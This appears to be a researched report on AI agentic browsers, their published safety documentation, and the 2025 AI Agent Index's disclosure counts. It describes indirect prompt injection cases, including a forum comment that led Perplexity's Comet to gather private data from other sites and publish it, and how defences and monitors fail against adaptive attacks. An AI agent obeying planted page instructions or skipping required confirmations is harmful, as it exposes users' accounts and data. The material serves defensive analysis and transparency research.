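# Agentic browsers launched with little published safety documentation

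## Agentic browsers and the documents that describe their risks

An agentic browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, whose AI can navigate, click, type and submit forms on the user's behalf. A chatbot with web search reads and summarises pages, but an agentic browser can also act on them, including in accounts where the user is already logged in. Google, Opera, The Browser Company, Perplexity and OpenAI all launched or previewed such a product between December 2024 and October 2025. They explained the risks mostly in launch posts, help pages and security blogs. A system card is a fuller alternative, in which the developer of a deployed AI system sets out which tests it ran, how it ran them, the results and the remaining risk.

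In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used AI agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues treat browser agents as a separate category. They attribute higher risk to this category because its products can run in the background, start on a trigger and complete transactions directly.

### One purchase, from request to order

Suppose a user asks for a blue T-shirt under $30 and adds that the shop has emailed a discount code. The user is logged in to the shop and the email account. The browser sends the request to an AI model, along with the open page's text or a picture of the page. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Google's Project Mariner worked from screenshots. The model returns a next step, such as opening the inbox. The browser carries it out and sends the content of the new page back to the model. The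 cycle repeats through the inbox, the search results, the product page and the cart.

Products differ in what they do at the payment page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the approach of Google's Chrome security team. The user can read a log of every step and take over at any time. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause" for a confirmation step, in which it either gets permission or leaves the last step to the user. That wording does not guarantee a pause. Chrome also pauses before the agent opens a banking or medical page, and it identifies these pages from a fixed list of sensitive sites, so this pause does not depend on a model's judgement. Spotting a consequential action on an arbitrary page is harder, and Parker writes that the team is still working on the edge cases.

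The model usually runs on the company's servers, while the browser can run either remotely or on the user's machine. ChatGPT agent used a remote browser on what OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) called "its own computer", and prompted users to log in there when a task required it. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's later browser, ChatGPT Atlas, ran on the user's machine, where the logins already were. In its launch post for Atlas, OpenAI invited new users to bring their saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser.

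The agent has the user's full access because, after a login, the browser attaches the same proof of identity to every request it sends to that site, whether the user or the agent caused it. The shop receives an order from a logged-in customer and can't easily tell that software placed it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, a post for the rival browser maker Brave, conclude that the agent operates with the user's full privileges across every logged-in session, including banks, company systems and private email. Chrome keeps stored passwords away from the model and asks the user before signing in with one. That helps with sites where the user is logged out, but not where the user is already logged in, as with the inbox in the T-shirt example.

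### The same-origin rule and how an agent gets around it

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep websites apart. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), a host name and a port. All three must match, so the HTTP and HTTPS versions of a site have different origins. According to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, a page can generally embed material from another origin but not read it. For instance, a page can display a picture from elsewhere, but its scripts cannot read the picture's data. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in a university security textbook, gives the example of a user who has a malicious page and Gmail open at once. The policy stops the malicious page from reading the user's mail or sending messages in the user's name.

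The same-origin policy restricts code inside web pages, but an agent works from outside them, as the user does. In the T-shirt purchase, the agent reads the discount code in the user's inbox and types it into the shop's checkout, as the user wanted. No script crosses from one origin to another, but the text passes from the email site to the model and then to the shop. A bank balance or a password-reset link could pass between sites the same way.

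Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows hostile instructions. Their employer was building a competing agent, but Google's engineers accept the point. Parker writes that a compromised agent with no limits on where it can go effectively bypasses Chrome's separation between sites. To restore that separation, Google has a separate component decide, for each task, which origins the agent may read and on which of those it may also click and type. In the T-shirt example, the agent could read the inbox and use the shop's site, but it would have no access to the user's bank.

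### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together as text and cannot reliably distinguish commands from material it should only read. The attacker does not have to break into anything. Parker lists malicious sites, third-party content in a frame on a legitimate page, and user reviews as places where the instructions can appear.

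OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes: the agent leaks data, takes an action the user did not intend, or gives a wrong answer. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated a data leak on Comet in the summer of 2025. A comment on a public forum made the assistant collect private data from other sites and publish it, when the user had asked only for a summary of the page.

Developers train models to give priority to the user's instructions, run a second program that scans pages for planted instructions, and (in Chrome) have a separate model vet each proposed action without seeing the page's unfiltered content. Attacks can still get past these defences. Parker calls the main planning model "inherently vulnerable" and concedes that the scanner cannot flag everything. A prospective user therefore needs to know the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts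 that achieve their aim. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made and of what kind. Whether anyone outside the company can learn the rate depends on what sort of document the company publishes.

### What each kind of document can establish

Eight kinds of document turn up around these products.

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
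| Launch post | What the product is for, who can use it, and from when | Whether anyone tested it for safety, unless the company adds results |
| Help page | Which settings and controls exist at present | Whether those controls work, and what the page contained last month |
| Security blog post | How the safeguards work and why the engineers chose them | How often the safeguards fail, unless the company adds rates |
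| Model card | Test results for the AI model alone | How the model behaves with tools, logins and permissions around it |
| System card | Tests, methods, results and remaining risk for the deployed system | Whatever the developer chose to leave out |
| Audit report | What an outside party examined, within a fixed scope and period, and what it found | Anything outside that scope, and any later version |
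| Security bulletin | That a particular flaw existed, and which release fixes it | How many other flaws exist |
| Bug bounty policy | Which flaws the company pays for, and how much | Whether anyone has looked, and what they found |

Help pages are easy to overrate because they describe what a setting should do without showing that it works. Google's page *How to use Project Mariner* adequately explained how users could keep their data out of model training and send feedback on a finished task. Plaintiffs in a class action in California federal court allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when its Browsing History Access Setting is off and the user has never opened the assistant, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026). A help page could not confirm or refute these allegations.

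A security blog post can be far more informative and still leave out test results. Parker describes each layer of Chrome's defences and admits that the first release has a simpler version of the per-task boundary, which tracks only the sites where the agent may act. He also describes automated red teaming, in which Google generates hostile test sites to attack its own product. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge every change they make, but Parker doesn't publish any rates.

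The gap between a model card and a system card is widest where a browser maker uses other companies' models. According to the AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry, Neon mainly uses models from OpenAI and Google and chooses among them by task. A card for any one of those models would not cover Neon's permissions or confirmation steps. Only an agent-specific evaluation, which tests the whole product with its tools and safeguards, could cover them. Staufer and colleagues found published evaluations of this kind for only four of the 30 agents they studied. Companies also lack an agreed template. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI systems, from datasheets to safety cases, but know of none comparable for agents except their own project's agent cards.

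Bulletins and bounties address individual flaws, and a reported fix may be incomplete. Chaikin and Sahib's final test on 13 August 2025 suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw they reported, but after publishing a week later they found that the patch did not fully stop that kind of attack. Google's bounty for Chrome's agent pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of its security boundaries. The bounty gives researchers a reason to look for flaws, but users can't learn from it what the researchers found.

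### The ChatGPT agent system card as a yardstick

OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent card on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched. The agent browsed remotely, but it did the same work as an agentic browser and faced the same attacks. OpenAI first described the agent's tools, which were a browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. It then listed safeguards against each of three risks (prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from the user). The agent asked before it completed a purchase or sent an email. On sensitive sites, such as a logged-in bank or email account, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent when the user went inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch, so that an injected instruction could not extract it, and restricted what the terminal could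 fetch from the network.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100% of financial transactions. The model resisted planted instructions in 99.5% of synthetic cases in a text-based browser and in 95% of cases drawn from red teaming in a visual one. It did worse against attempts to steal data, scoring 78% when the data was already in the conversation and 67% when the agent would have had to fetch it. OpenAI also published the scores of an earlier agent, the version of Operator built on the o3 model, which did better on those two tests, with 80% and 75%. The scores cover the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmation steps around it, so 67% does not mean that a third of real attacks would succeed. OpenAI gives no figure for the full set of defences against prompt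 injection.

Six questions follow from the card, and a reader can put them to any agentic browser.

1. What can the agent see and do? OpenAI lists the tools, the data sources and the limits on each.
2. When does it ask for approval? OpenAI names the kinds of action that trigger a confirmation and measures how reliably the agent stops.
3. What did anyone test, and who did the testing? OpenAI ran its own evaluations and brought in several cybersecurity organisations for prompt injection, without naming them. For biological misuse it names its outside testers, among them SecureBio, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute.
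4. What were the results? OpenAI describes each test beside its score, so a reader can see that the 99.5% came from synthetic examples and the lower figures from harder ones.
5. Which flaws did testers find, and did the company fix them? On biology OpenAI gives counts: the UK institute found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. On prompt injection it withholds the details so as not to help future attackers.
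6. What risk remains? On biology OpenAI lists several remaining risks, including attacks nobody has yet discovered, and argues that each is small enough. On prompt injection it warns that the impact could be higher than for its earlier products, because the agent has more tools at once, and goes little further.

This is a fairly modest standard for browsers. The card's fullest answers are about biological weapons. On the last two questions, it has less detail about prompt injection, the risk that matters most to someone shopping with their inbox open. A browser maker could match the card's coverage of prompt injection without revealing how any attack works.

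### Six launches and their present status

The products launched within eleven months of each other. By December 2026 two of them had closed.

- 11 December 2024: Google's Project Mariner, an experimental agent. Google shut it down on 4 May 2026 without prior warning, as APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) relates, and moved the technology into other products. Chrome had by then acquired an agent of its own, auto browse, which Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) dates to 28 January 2026.
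- March 2025: Opera's Browser Operator, a preview of an agent inside Opera's existing browser. Its present status is unclear. When Opera opened Neon to the public in December 2025, it described the free AI features in its main browsers under another name, Opera AI.
- June 2025: the beta of Dia, from The Browser Company. Dia opened to all Mac users in October 2025, the month in which the software company Atlassian completed its purchase of the maker, according to *Dia (web browser)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.
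- 9 July 2025: Perplexity's Comet. It remains in use, and Perplexity was still updating it in October 2026, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*. A month earlier Perplexity had put the agent's control of the browser behind a system of credits, to the anger of some paying subscribers.
- 30 September 2025: Opera Neon, which Opera first offered by invitation. MacRumors' *Opera's Agentic AI Browser Neon Launches With Subscription Model* (2025) noted at the time that it could complete transactions for the user. Since December 2025 anyone can subscribe, for $19.90 a month.
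- 21 October 2025: ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI announced its end on 9 July 2026 and set 9 August as the last day, which gave the browser a life of less than ten months, as Notebookcheck (2026) calculated. 9to5Mac reported that browser tools in the ChatGPT desktop app took its place.

Companies also change the documents when they close products. Google replaced Mariner's landing page with a shutdown notice, and OpenAI now labels its ChatGPT agent launch post as outdated. Anyone who wants to know what users could read in 2025 needs dated copies. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked, and used 31 December 2025 as the cutoff for including agents.

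## How missing documentation was counted

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on the safety of 30 AI agents and counted how often they found none. They released their findings as the Index in February 2026 and published a peer-reviewed version in June at an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their count supports the view that agentic browsers came with little safety documentation, but the percentage for browsers is based on only five products, two of which are not browsers in the ordinary sense.

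### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found mainly by querying language models, and screened them against three sets of rules.

- **Agency:** The agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision. In practice this meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things in its environment as well as converse.
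- **Impact:** The agent needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth $1 billion or had joined one of several industry safety and transparency initiatives.
- **Practicality:** The agent had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. This rule excluded limited pre-releases.

For each of the 30 agents that passed, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields, on matters ranging from price and legal ownership to memory and emergency stops. Seven authors divided the work by field, so that the same person judged the same question for every agent. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. Reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, and the team settled these by discussion. The team also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

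The team used only public material in English or Chinese, such as documentation, demos and published papers. They opened accounts where they could to look at an agent's interface, but they did not test how any agent behaved. On 12 December 2025 they sent each company a draft of its entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. About 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The entries describe the products as of the 31 December 2025 cutoff.

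### "None found" and "None"

The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information for a field, and "None" only for a confirmed absence. "None found" for outside testing could therefore mean that the company never hired a tester, that it hired one and kept the report private, or that the researchers missed a public document.

The correction round partly checked for missed documents. The email to companies explained what "None found" meant, and a company with a public test report had an obvious reason to send the link. But most companies did not reply, which does not confirm that their entries were right.

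Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. These figures reflect what a careful outsider could learn at the end of 2025, so developers may have tested some of the 25 without publishing the results.

The researchers did not always apply the labels "None" and "None found" strictly. The AI Agent Index entry for AutoGLM, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, has "None" for technical standards because the documents never mention any, which is closer to the meaning of "None found". The chart behind the Index's overall total of 227 empty fields out of 1,350 also gives both labels the same colour. A separate chart of the safety fields counts only "None found".

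### The eight safety fields

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The table shows how many agents were marked "None found" in each, according to the chart by Staufer and colleagues.

| Field | What belongs in it | Agents marked "None found", of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Built-in protections against harmful actions | 9 |
| Sandboxing | Whatever isolates the agent from other systems, such as a virtual machine | 17 |
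| Risk evaluation | The kinds of risk the developer assessed | 19 |
| Safety evaluations | The developer's own safety tests and their results | 21 |
| Third-party testing | Outside tests of the agent itself, not general compliance audits | 22 |
| Benchmarks | Capability scores that the developer reports | 15 |
| Bug bounty | A reward programme or a policy for reporting flaws | 8 |
| Known incidents | Safety incidents or vulnerabilities from 2025 | 22 |

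Staufer and colleagues looked at eight safety fields for each of 30 agents, or 240 fields in total, and found no information for 135 of them (56%). Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, had the highest share of empty fields (69 of 104, or 66%), followed by browser agents (24 of 40, or 60%) and chat agents (42 of 96, or 44%).

Companies described safeguards much more often than they published evidence that they had tested their agents. In the three fields on protections (guardrails, sandboxing and bug bounties), 34 of 90 entries are empty, or 38%. In the three fields on risk assessment and testing, 62 of 90 are empty, or 69%.

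Two of the eight fields, benchmark scores and incidents, are awkward measures of safety disclosure. Benchmark scores show what an agent can do, and a developer could publish many of them without saying anything about risk. An empty incident field may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked. The incident fields for Comet and Opera Neon contain flaws that outside researchers found, so successful attacks made both browsers look better documented. Excluding benchmark scores and incidents barely changes the overall result, and 96 (53%) of the remaining 180 fields are empty.

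### Five products behind the browser figure

The 40 browser fields are the eight safety fields in each of the AI Agent Index's entries for Comet, Opera Neon, ChatGPT Atlas, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop. Four fields are empty for Comet, four for Neon and six for Mobile-Agent, so Atlas and UI-TARS-desktop must account for the other ten of the 24 empty fields.

With so few products, the browser figure depends heavily on which ones are included. Alibaba advertises Mobile-Agent for operating phones, televisions, computers and in-vehicle systems. Staufer and colleagues put it in the browser category because that category also includes agents that run directly on a phone or desktop. Without Mobile-Agent, the browser figure falls to 18 of 32, or 56%. The AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use, which its maker promotes as browsing "like a human", as an enterprise agent.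 Yet in their discussion of autonomy, Staufer and colleagues appear to treat it as one of the five browser agents.

Some of the best-known agentic browsers are missing. Project Mariner was a candidate but did not make the final 30. Dia and Microsoft Edge are not among the published candidates, so the researchers seem never to have screened them. If Dia had been included as a sixth browser, the browser figure would have risen to 67% with all eight of its safety fields empty, or dropped to 50% with all eight filled.

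The order of the categories could change about as easily. Each field accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the browser figure, and three more empty fields would have put browser agents above enterprise agents. The order of browser and chat agents is less likely to change, since seven of the empty browser fields would have to be filled to bring the browser figure below the chat figure.

The finding that browser agents operate with the most autonomy is based on the same small group. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale. At level 4 the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, and at level 5 the user can only watch. They place browser agents in general at levels 4 and 5. That fits their entries for Comet and Mobile-Agent, but they put Neon at level 3 and Atlas between levels 2 and 4. Applying the general rating to every agentic browser would therefore overestimate how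 independently some of them work.

### What a filled field can hold

A filled field may contain very little, and the average length is 14 words. In the AI Agent Index entry for Comet, the bug bounty field contains the word "Yes" and a link, and the risk evaluation field has one sentence naming prompt injection as the target of Perplexity's testing. Both count as filled, just as a detailed report would.

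Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same problem, even though it was the only product in the Index with information in all eight fields. Staufer and colleagues print its entry as a sample. The fields for risk evaluation and safety evaluations contain the same short remark, that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that runs inside Claude Code, has a section on agentic misuse. The researchers' instructions were to judge the agent and not to count evaluations of the underlying model alone unless they were properly put in context. A section on agentic misuse may well meet that condition, but the entry gives no results from it.

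The published totals suggest that this happened elsewhere too. Safety evaluations are marked "None found" for 21 agents, but 25 disclose no internal safety results, so four entries apparently contain something other than results. Fifteen agents have an entry under benchmarks, but Staufer and colleagues count only nine that report scores on computer use or coding. Counting empty fields therefore understates the lack of published evidence.

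At least one discrepancy runs in the other direction. Staufer and colleagues say that only three agents, Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex, have documented third-party testing. But the AI Agent Index's entry for *ChatGPT Agent*, which is not one of the three, lists outside biological evaluations and red teaming by SecureBio. The result for browser agents is the same either way, since none of the five is on the list.

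These problems affect the claim that developers share far more about capabilities than about safety. Developers report capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five. The difference is not enormous, and most developers published neither kind of result.

### Four system cards or two

In their main findings, Staufer and colleagues count four products with agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in their case study of ChatGPT agent, they say only two systems have a "dedicated" card: ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

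They do not explain the difference. "Dedicated" may be a stricter test that would exclude Claude Code because its evidence is in a model's card. The count also includes Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which does not appear under that name among the 30 agents on the AI Agent Index website. Google's entries there are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, so "four of 30" is slightly less exact than it looks.

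According to *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index's method page, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only these same four of them disclosed agentic safety evaluations. The result for browsers is the same whichever count is right, because neither list includes Comet, Neon, Atlas, Mobile-Agent or UI-TARS-desktop. Their absence is firmer evidence about agentic browsers than the 60% figure, because it does not depend on how the researchers treated a one-line entry or which eight fields they chose.

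### How the figures changed in 2026

*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge announcement of 20 February 2026, used an early version of the numbers that gave browser agents a worse ranking. It put them last for transparency, with 64% of their safety fields missing, compared with 63% for enterprise agents and 43% for chat agents.

The 64% figure for browser agents cannot be right, because 25 empty fields out of 40 would be 62.5% and 26 would be 65%. The browser and enterprise labels appear to have been swapped, since 67 of the 104 enterprise fields would give 64% and 25 of the 40 browser fields would round to 63%. With the labels corrected, enterprise agents had the highest share of empty fields in February as well as in the conference version.

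The text of the later paper gives 135 empty fields, but its chart of the eight safety fields adds up to 133. The early percentages also imply 133 empty fields (67 enterprise, 25 browser and 41 chat), so Staufer and colleagues probably did not update the chart after their last corrections.

Other totals changed more. The University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields across the whole Index and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, while the conference version lists 227 empty fields and eight such agents. The counts stayed at four for agents with agent-specific system cards, 25 for missing internal results and 23 for missing third-party testing. Both versions describe the end of 2025, so the changes reflect revised entries and do not show whether companies became more open or more secretive during 2026.

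Both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Agent Index found shortcomings in safety transparency, but a change in the percentages between them could come from the new selection of agents or the new questions. The 2024 edition documented 67 agents, including a number from academic research groups, while the 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth. Staufer and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also has a 2025 edition, assesses the companies that develop underlying models, so its scores cannot replace a new count of agent documentation.

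The set of products has changed as well. Chrome's auto browse arrived too late for the 2025 Index, and Atlas has since closed.

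## Assurances without results: Google's Project Mariner

Google announced Project Mariner on 11 December 2024 in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), a post that also announced the AI model behind it. Mariner was an experimental Chrome extension that read the text, images, code and forms on the user's screen and used them to complete tasks. Only "trusted testers" could try it. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave one capability score and two concrete limits for Mariner, and otherwise described safety as work in progress.

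### What readers could check in the launch post

| Statement by Hassabis | Kind | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of web tasks | Checkable fact | Compare it with other agents' scores, but not rerun the test without access |
| It can type, scroll and click only in the active tab | Checkable fact | Confirm it, as a trusted tester |
| It asks before "certain sensitive actions", such as a purchase | Partly checkable fact | Try a purchase, as a trusted tester, and guess at the other actions |
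| Google is working to make the model put the user's instructions above injected ones | Intention | Wait for results |
| Google is researching new risks and ways to reduce them | Reference to unpublished work | Nothing, without the research |
| Google works with outside experts | Reference to unpublished work | Nothing, without names or findings |
| Google is performing "extensive risk assessments" and safety evaluations | Reference to unpublished work | Nothing, without methods or results |
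| An internal committee helped to identify risks | Reference to unpublished work | Nothing, without the list of risks |

WebVoyager tests agents on complete tasks on real websites. Google called Mariner's score state of the art, but an agent can do well on ordinary pages and still follow malicious instructions on a hostile one. Hassabis admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, but he gave no comparable information about attacks.

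The active-tab limit was the clearest safeguard in the post. Mariner could act only in the user's active tab, so anyone watching could see an unwanted click as it happened. The confirmation step was vaguer, since Hassabis named only one action that would trigger it and did not report how often Mariner skipped it.

On prompt injection, Hassabis wrote that Google was "working to ensure" that the model learned to prioritise the user's instructions, and in the next sentence that this "prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts". Training that was still under way could not yet have prevented such attacks reliably, but a quick reader could easily have thought that the protection already worked.

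It is also unclear how much of the risk assessment work concerned Mariner. Hassabis mentioned the assessments in a section on Gemini 2.0 Flash and all of Google's research prototypes, which included a coding agent and a general assistant called Project Astra.

### The entry in the 2024 AI Agent Index

The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index describes Mariner while it was still behind a waitlist. Its entry lists "None" for safety evaluations and for outside red teaming, and "Unknown" for guardrails and for monitoring and shutdown procedures.

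The entry was wrong to list Mariner's guardrails as "Unknown". Google had published both the active-tab limit and the purchase confirmation by 11 December, which the researchers recorded as Mariner's debut date. "None" was correct for published safety results, but the entry would have been more accurate if it had also noted Hassabis's statement that evaluations were taking place.

The Index also listed a WebVoyager score of 90.5%, seven points above the 83.5% in the launch post. Hassabis specified that the lower score was for a "single agent setup", so the higher one may come from a different configuration, but the entry doesn't explain the difference. The 2025 edition left Mariner out, so the Index never covered the version that Google released to paying subscribers.

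### The paid release and the end of the active-tab limit

Google opened Mariner to US subscribers of its paid AI Ultra plan on 20 May 2025, according to Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025). Subscribers could run up to ten tasks at once. The tasks now ran in browsers on virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a company's servers, instead of in the user's own Chrome.

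The old limit made no sense in this design, because the user no longer had to keep a tab open for Mariner to work in. Google's help page for the new version did not mention the limit or explain its removal, which was probably for convenience. The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Google I/O Afterparty*, which featured three Google Labs leaders, describes Mariner's earlier form as a "disruptive browser takeover" and its later form as a background assistant.

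The move limited what a hijacked agent could reach at first, because a remote browser does not start with all the logins in the user's own browser. But many useful tasks require a login. Google DeepMind's product page, *Project Mariner*, advertised an agent that found a furniture order in the user's email and then looked for someone on Taskrabbit to assemble it. In another example, the agent took a recipe from the user's Google Drive and ordered the missing ingredients on Instacart. Both tasks combine private data with actions on an outside site, which is what an attacker needs to steal the data.

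Supervision also became harder, because nobody can closely watch ten tasks at once. Google offered a live view, screen captures and a written list of steps for each task, and users could pause or cancel at any time. These were good tools for watching a single task.

Google's chief executive presented the new version without new safety evidence. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, described its multitasking and its "teach and repeat" feature, in which the user demonstrates a task once and Mariner learns a plan for similar ones. He reported no tests of how Mariner handled hostile pages.

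Google did publish safety research on its models that day. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on indirect prompt injection and did not mention Mariner. The white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), compares attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, so Google was willing to publish such figures. However, the researchers tested the models on email and calendar tasks, not web browsing.

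The team also found that several defences worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. Google DeepMind warned that tests using only fixed attacks offer "a false sense of security". By that standard, Mariner's users needed to know whether anyone had tried adaptive attacks on it, but Google did not tell them in the launch post or on the help page.

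### What the help page promised

The help page was the fullest public account of Mariner's safeguards. Google listed three.

- **Confirmation:** Before a step with significant consequences, such as accepting terms of service or completing a payment, Mariner had a mechanism that "aims to request" the user's approval.
- **Prohibited tasks:** Mariner had safeguards "intended to help it recognize" and refuse certain harmful requests, including some that broke Google's usage policy.
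- **Take over:** On certain websites, or when a task called for a password or payment details, Mariner "may pause" and ask the user to enter the information by hand.

All of these descriptions are hedged. In December 2024 Hassabis had written simply that Mariner "asks users for final confirmation" before certain actions. The later wording was less reassuring but probably more accurate. Google also said that the reliability of the safeguards was "still under active development", that Mariner might not always ask for confirmation, and that it might fail to recognise some prohibited tasks.

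In this warning, Google told users that the safeguards could fail but not how often. A user would reasonably behave differently if Mariner skipped one confirmation in ten rather than one in ten thousand. OpenAI had included such a figure in its system card for ChatGPT agent, but Mariner users had no similar figure.

Google asked users to make up for the uncertainty by supervising Mariner closely during important tasks, on logged-in sites with sensitive data, and wherever a mistake could do harm. It said the safety features were "not a substitute for your active oversight". That advice is sensible for one task but fits poorly with a product whose main new feature was running ten tasks at once.

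The safety section of the product page was only one sentence, in which Google DeepMind recognised its responsibility and aimed "to prioritize safety and security in all our efforts". A subscriber who read only that page would not have learned about the confirmation step or that it could fail. Together, the two pages answered the first two of the six questions, on what the agent can do and when it asks for approval, and acknowledged some remaining risk. They contained nothing on tests, results or fixed flaws.

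### Was Mariner too early for a system card?

Google had a reasonable case for publishing little in December 2024. Mariner was a research prototype, its testers presumably knew that, and the engineers could have changed it enough within weeks to make any results obsolete. Hassabis described the approach as "exploratory and gradual". A small release also limits the harm from an undiscovered flaw.

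The case for not publishing safety results became much weaker in May 2025. Google still called Mariner a research prototype, but any adult in the United States with a personal Google account could get it by paying for AI Ultra. Subscribers could use it with their real email, files and shopping accounts. Mariner then stayed available for almost a year, more than twice as long as the period before the paid release. Google could have published dated results and updated them if changes to the product made them out of date.

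OpenAI published test results for ChatGPT agent in a system card on the day the agent launched, less than two months after Mariner's paid release. This suggests that it was not too early for Google to publish results for Mariner.

### The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use card

The closest thing to a system or model card for Mariner appeared on 7 October 2025, when Google released a model specialised in operating web browsers. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) disclosed that versions of this model had been powering Mariner. The post refers to a "System Card", but the document is titled "Model Card" and covers the model that developers could build into their own products.

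Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is specific about capabilities. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the model scored 88.9% on the official leaderboard and 79.9% when Browserbase, an outside company, tested it under different conditions. In a companion document, Google described its own test conditions for another benchmark in enough detail for outsiders to attempt a repeat, listing the functions it had switched off, the instructions it had deleted and the model settings it had left unchanged.

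On safety, Google relied on the evaluations that it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model from which it had built this one. It also listed further kinds of testing, including red teaming by specialist teams and evaluations by people outside the development team. Google then announced that results from some internal safety evaluations "are listed below". What follows is a description of three risks and the safeguards against them, without any scores:

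1. Deliberate attacks, including prompt injection through websites.
2. Mistakes during ordinary use, such as clicking the wrong button or taking an irreversible step.
3. The release of harmful or sensitive information.

The safeguards were more concrete than anything Google had published about Mariner. Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions. A separate system checked the model's actions, blocking some and requiring confirmation for others, such as making payments, accessing health or financial records, sending messages and changing files. Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing a required confirmation. But without failure rates, developers could not tell how well these safeguards worked. Google DeepMind urged them to test their own systems thoroughly before launch.

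Google also decided that the model did not need an assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks from advanced AI. It reasoned that the model could only control browser and mobile interfaces. That may be a fair reason to skip tests for risks such as help with biological weapons, but it has little bearing on everyday risk, since people use browsers to bank, shop and read their email.

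Staufer and colleagues count this card as one of four agent-specific system cards. The label is defensible because the card describes risks particular to agents, but it reports no attack success rate.

### Chrome's security post and the shutdown

Google's next substantial document was much better. In a post on 8 December 2025, almost exactly a year after Mariner's launch, Parker explained the defences around Chrome's coming agent, auto browse. Google released the agent seven weeks later, so users and researchers could read about the design first.

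Parker gave enough detail for an outside engineer to look for weaknesses. The model that vets actions receives only a short description of each one, and if it rejects several in a row, the main model can return control to the user. Chrome also blocks any web address the main model writes unless it is a known public one, because an agent could otherwise leak private information by putting it in an address. An engineer might ask whether a vetting model that receives so little information can recognise a harmful action that resembles the user's task.

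One of Chrome's defences is spotlighting, a technique that steers the model towards the user's instructions and away from those on the page. Google DeepMind had reported in May that spotlighting became much less effective against adaptive attacks. Parker did not rely on it alone, and the other layers may well make up for its weakness, but outsiders cannot tell without attack success rates.

Google had moved staff off Project Mariner by March 2026, according to a *Wired* report that Android Authority cited. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May. *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (Roth, 2026) reported that the technology remained in use in Gemini Agent and in AI Mode, a feature of Google Search. Almost 17 months after the launch, there were still no known public results from safety tests of Mariner as a product.

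### Documentation for Mariner's successors

Google introduced Gemini Agent alongside its Gemini 3 model, at first for AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, as Android Authority reported. It works partly in a remote browser, as Mariner did. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* repeats Mariner's three safeguards and improves on the old help page. It explains prompt injection in plain language, with examples such as an agent posting private information from the user's email on a public website. It also lists more of the actions that should trigger a confirmation, including sending messages and submitting web forms.

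Some of the warnings cover risks that users would not easily guess. The remote browser saves login cookies until someone deletes them, so the agent can start a new task already logged in. If a user asks Gemini Agent to do something in Gmail through the browser, it may do so even when the user has disconnected Gmail from Gemini. A scheduled task can also run while the user is offline and unable to stop it.

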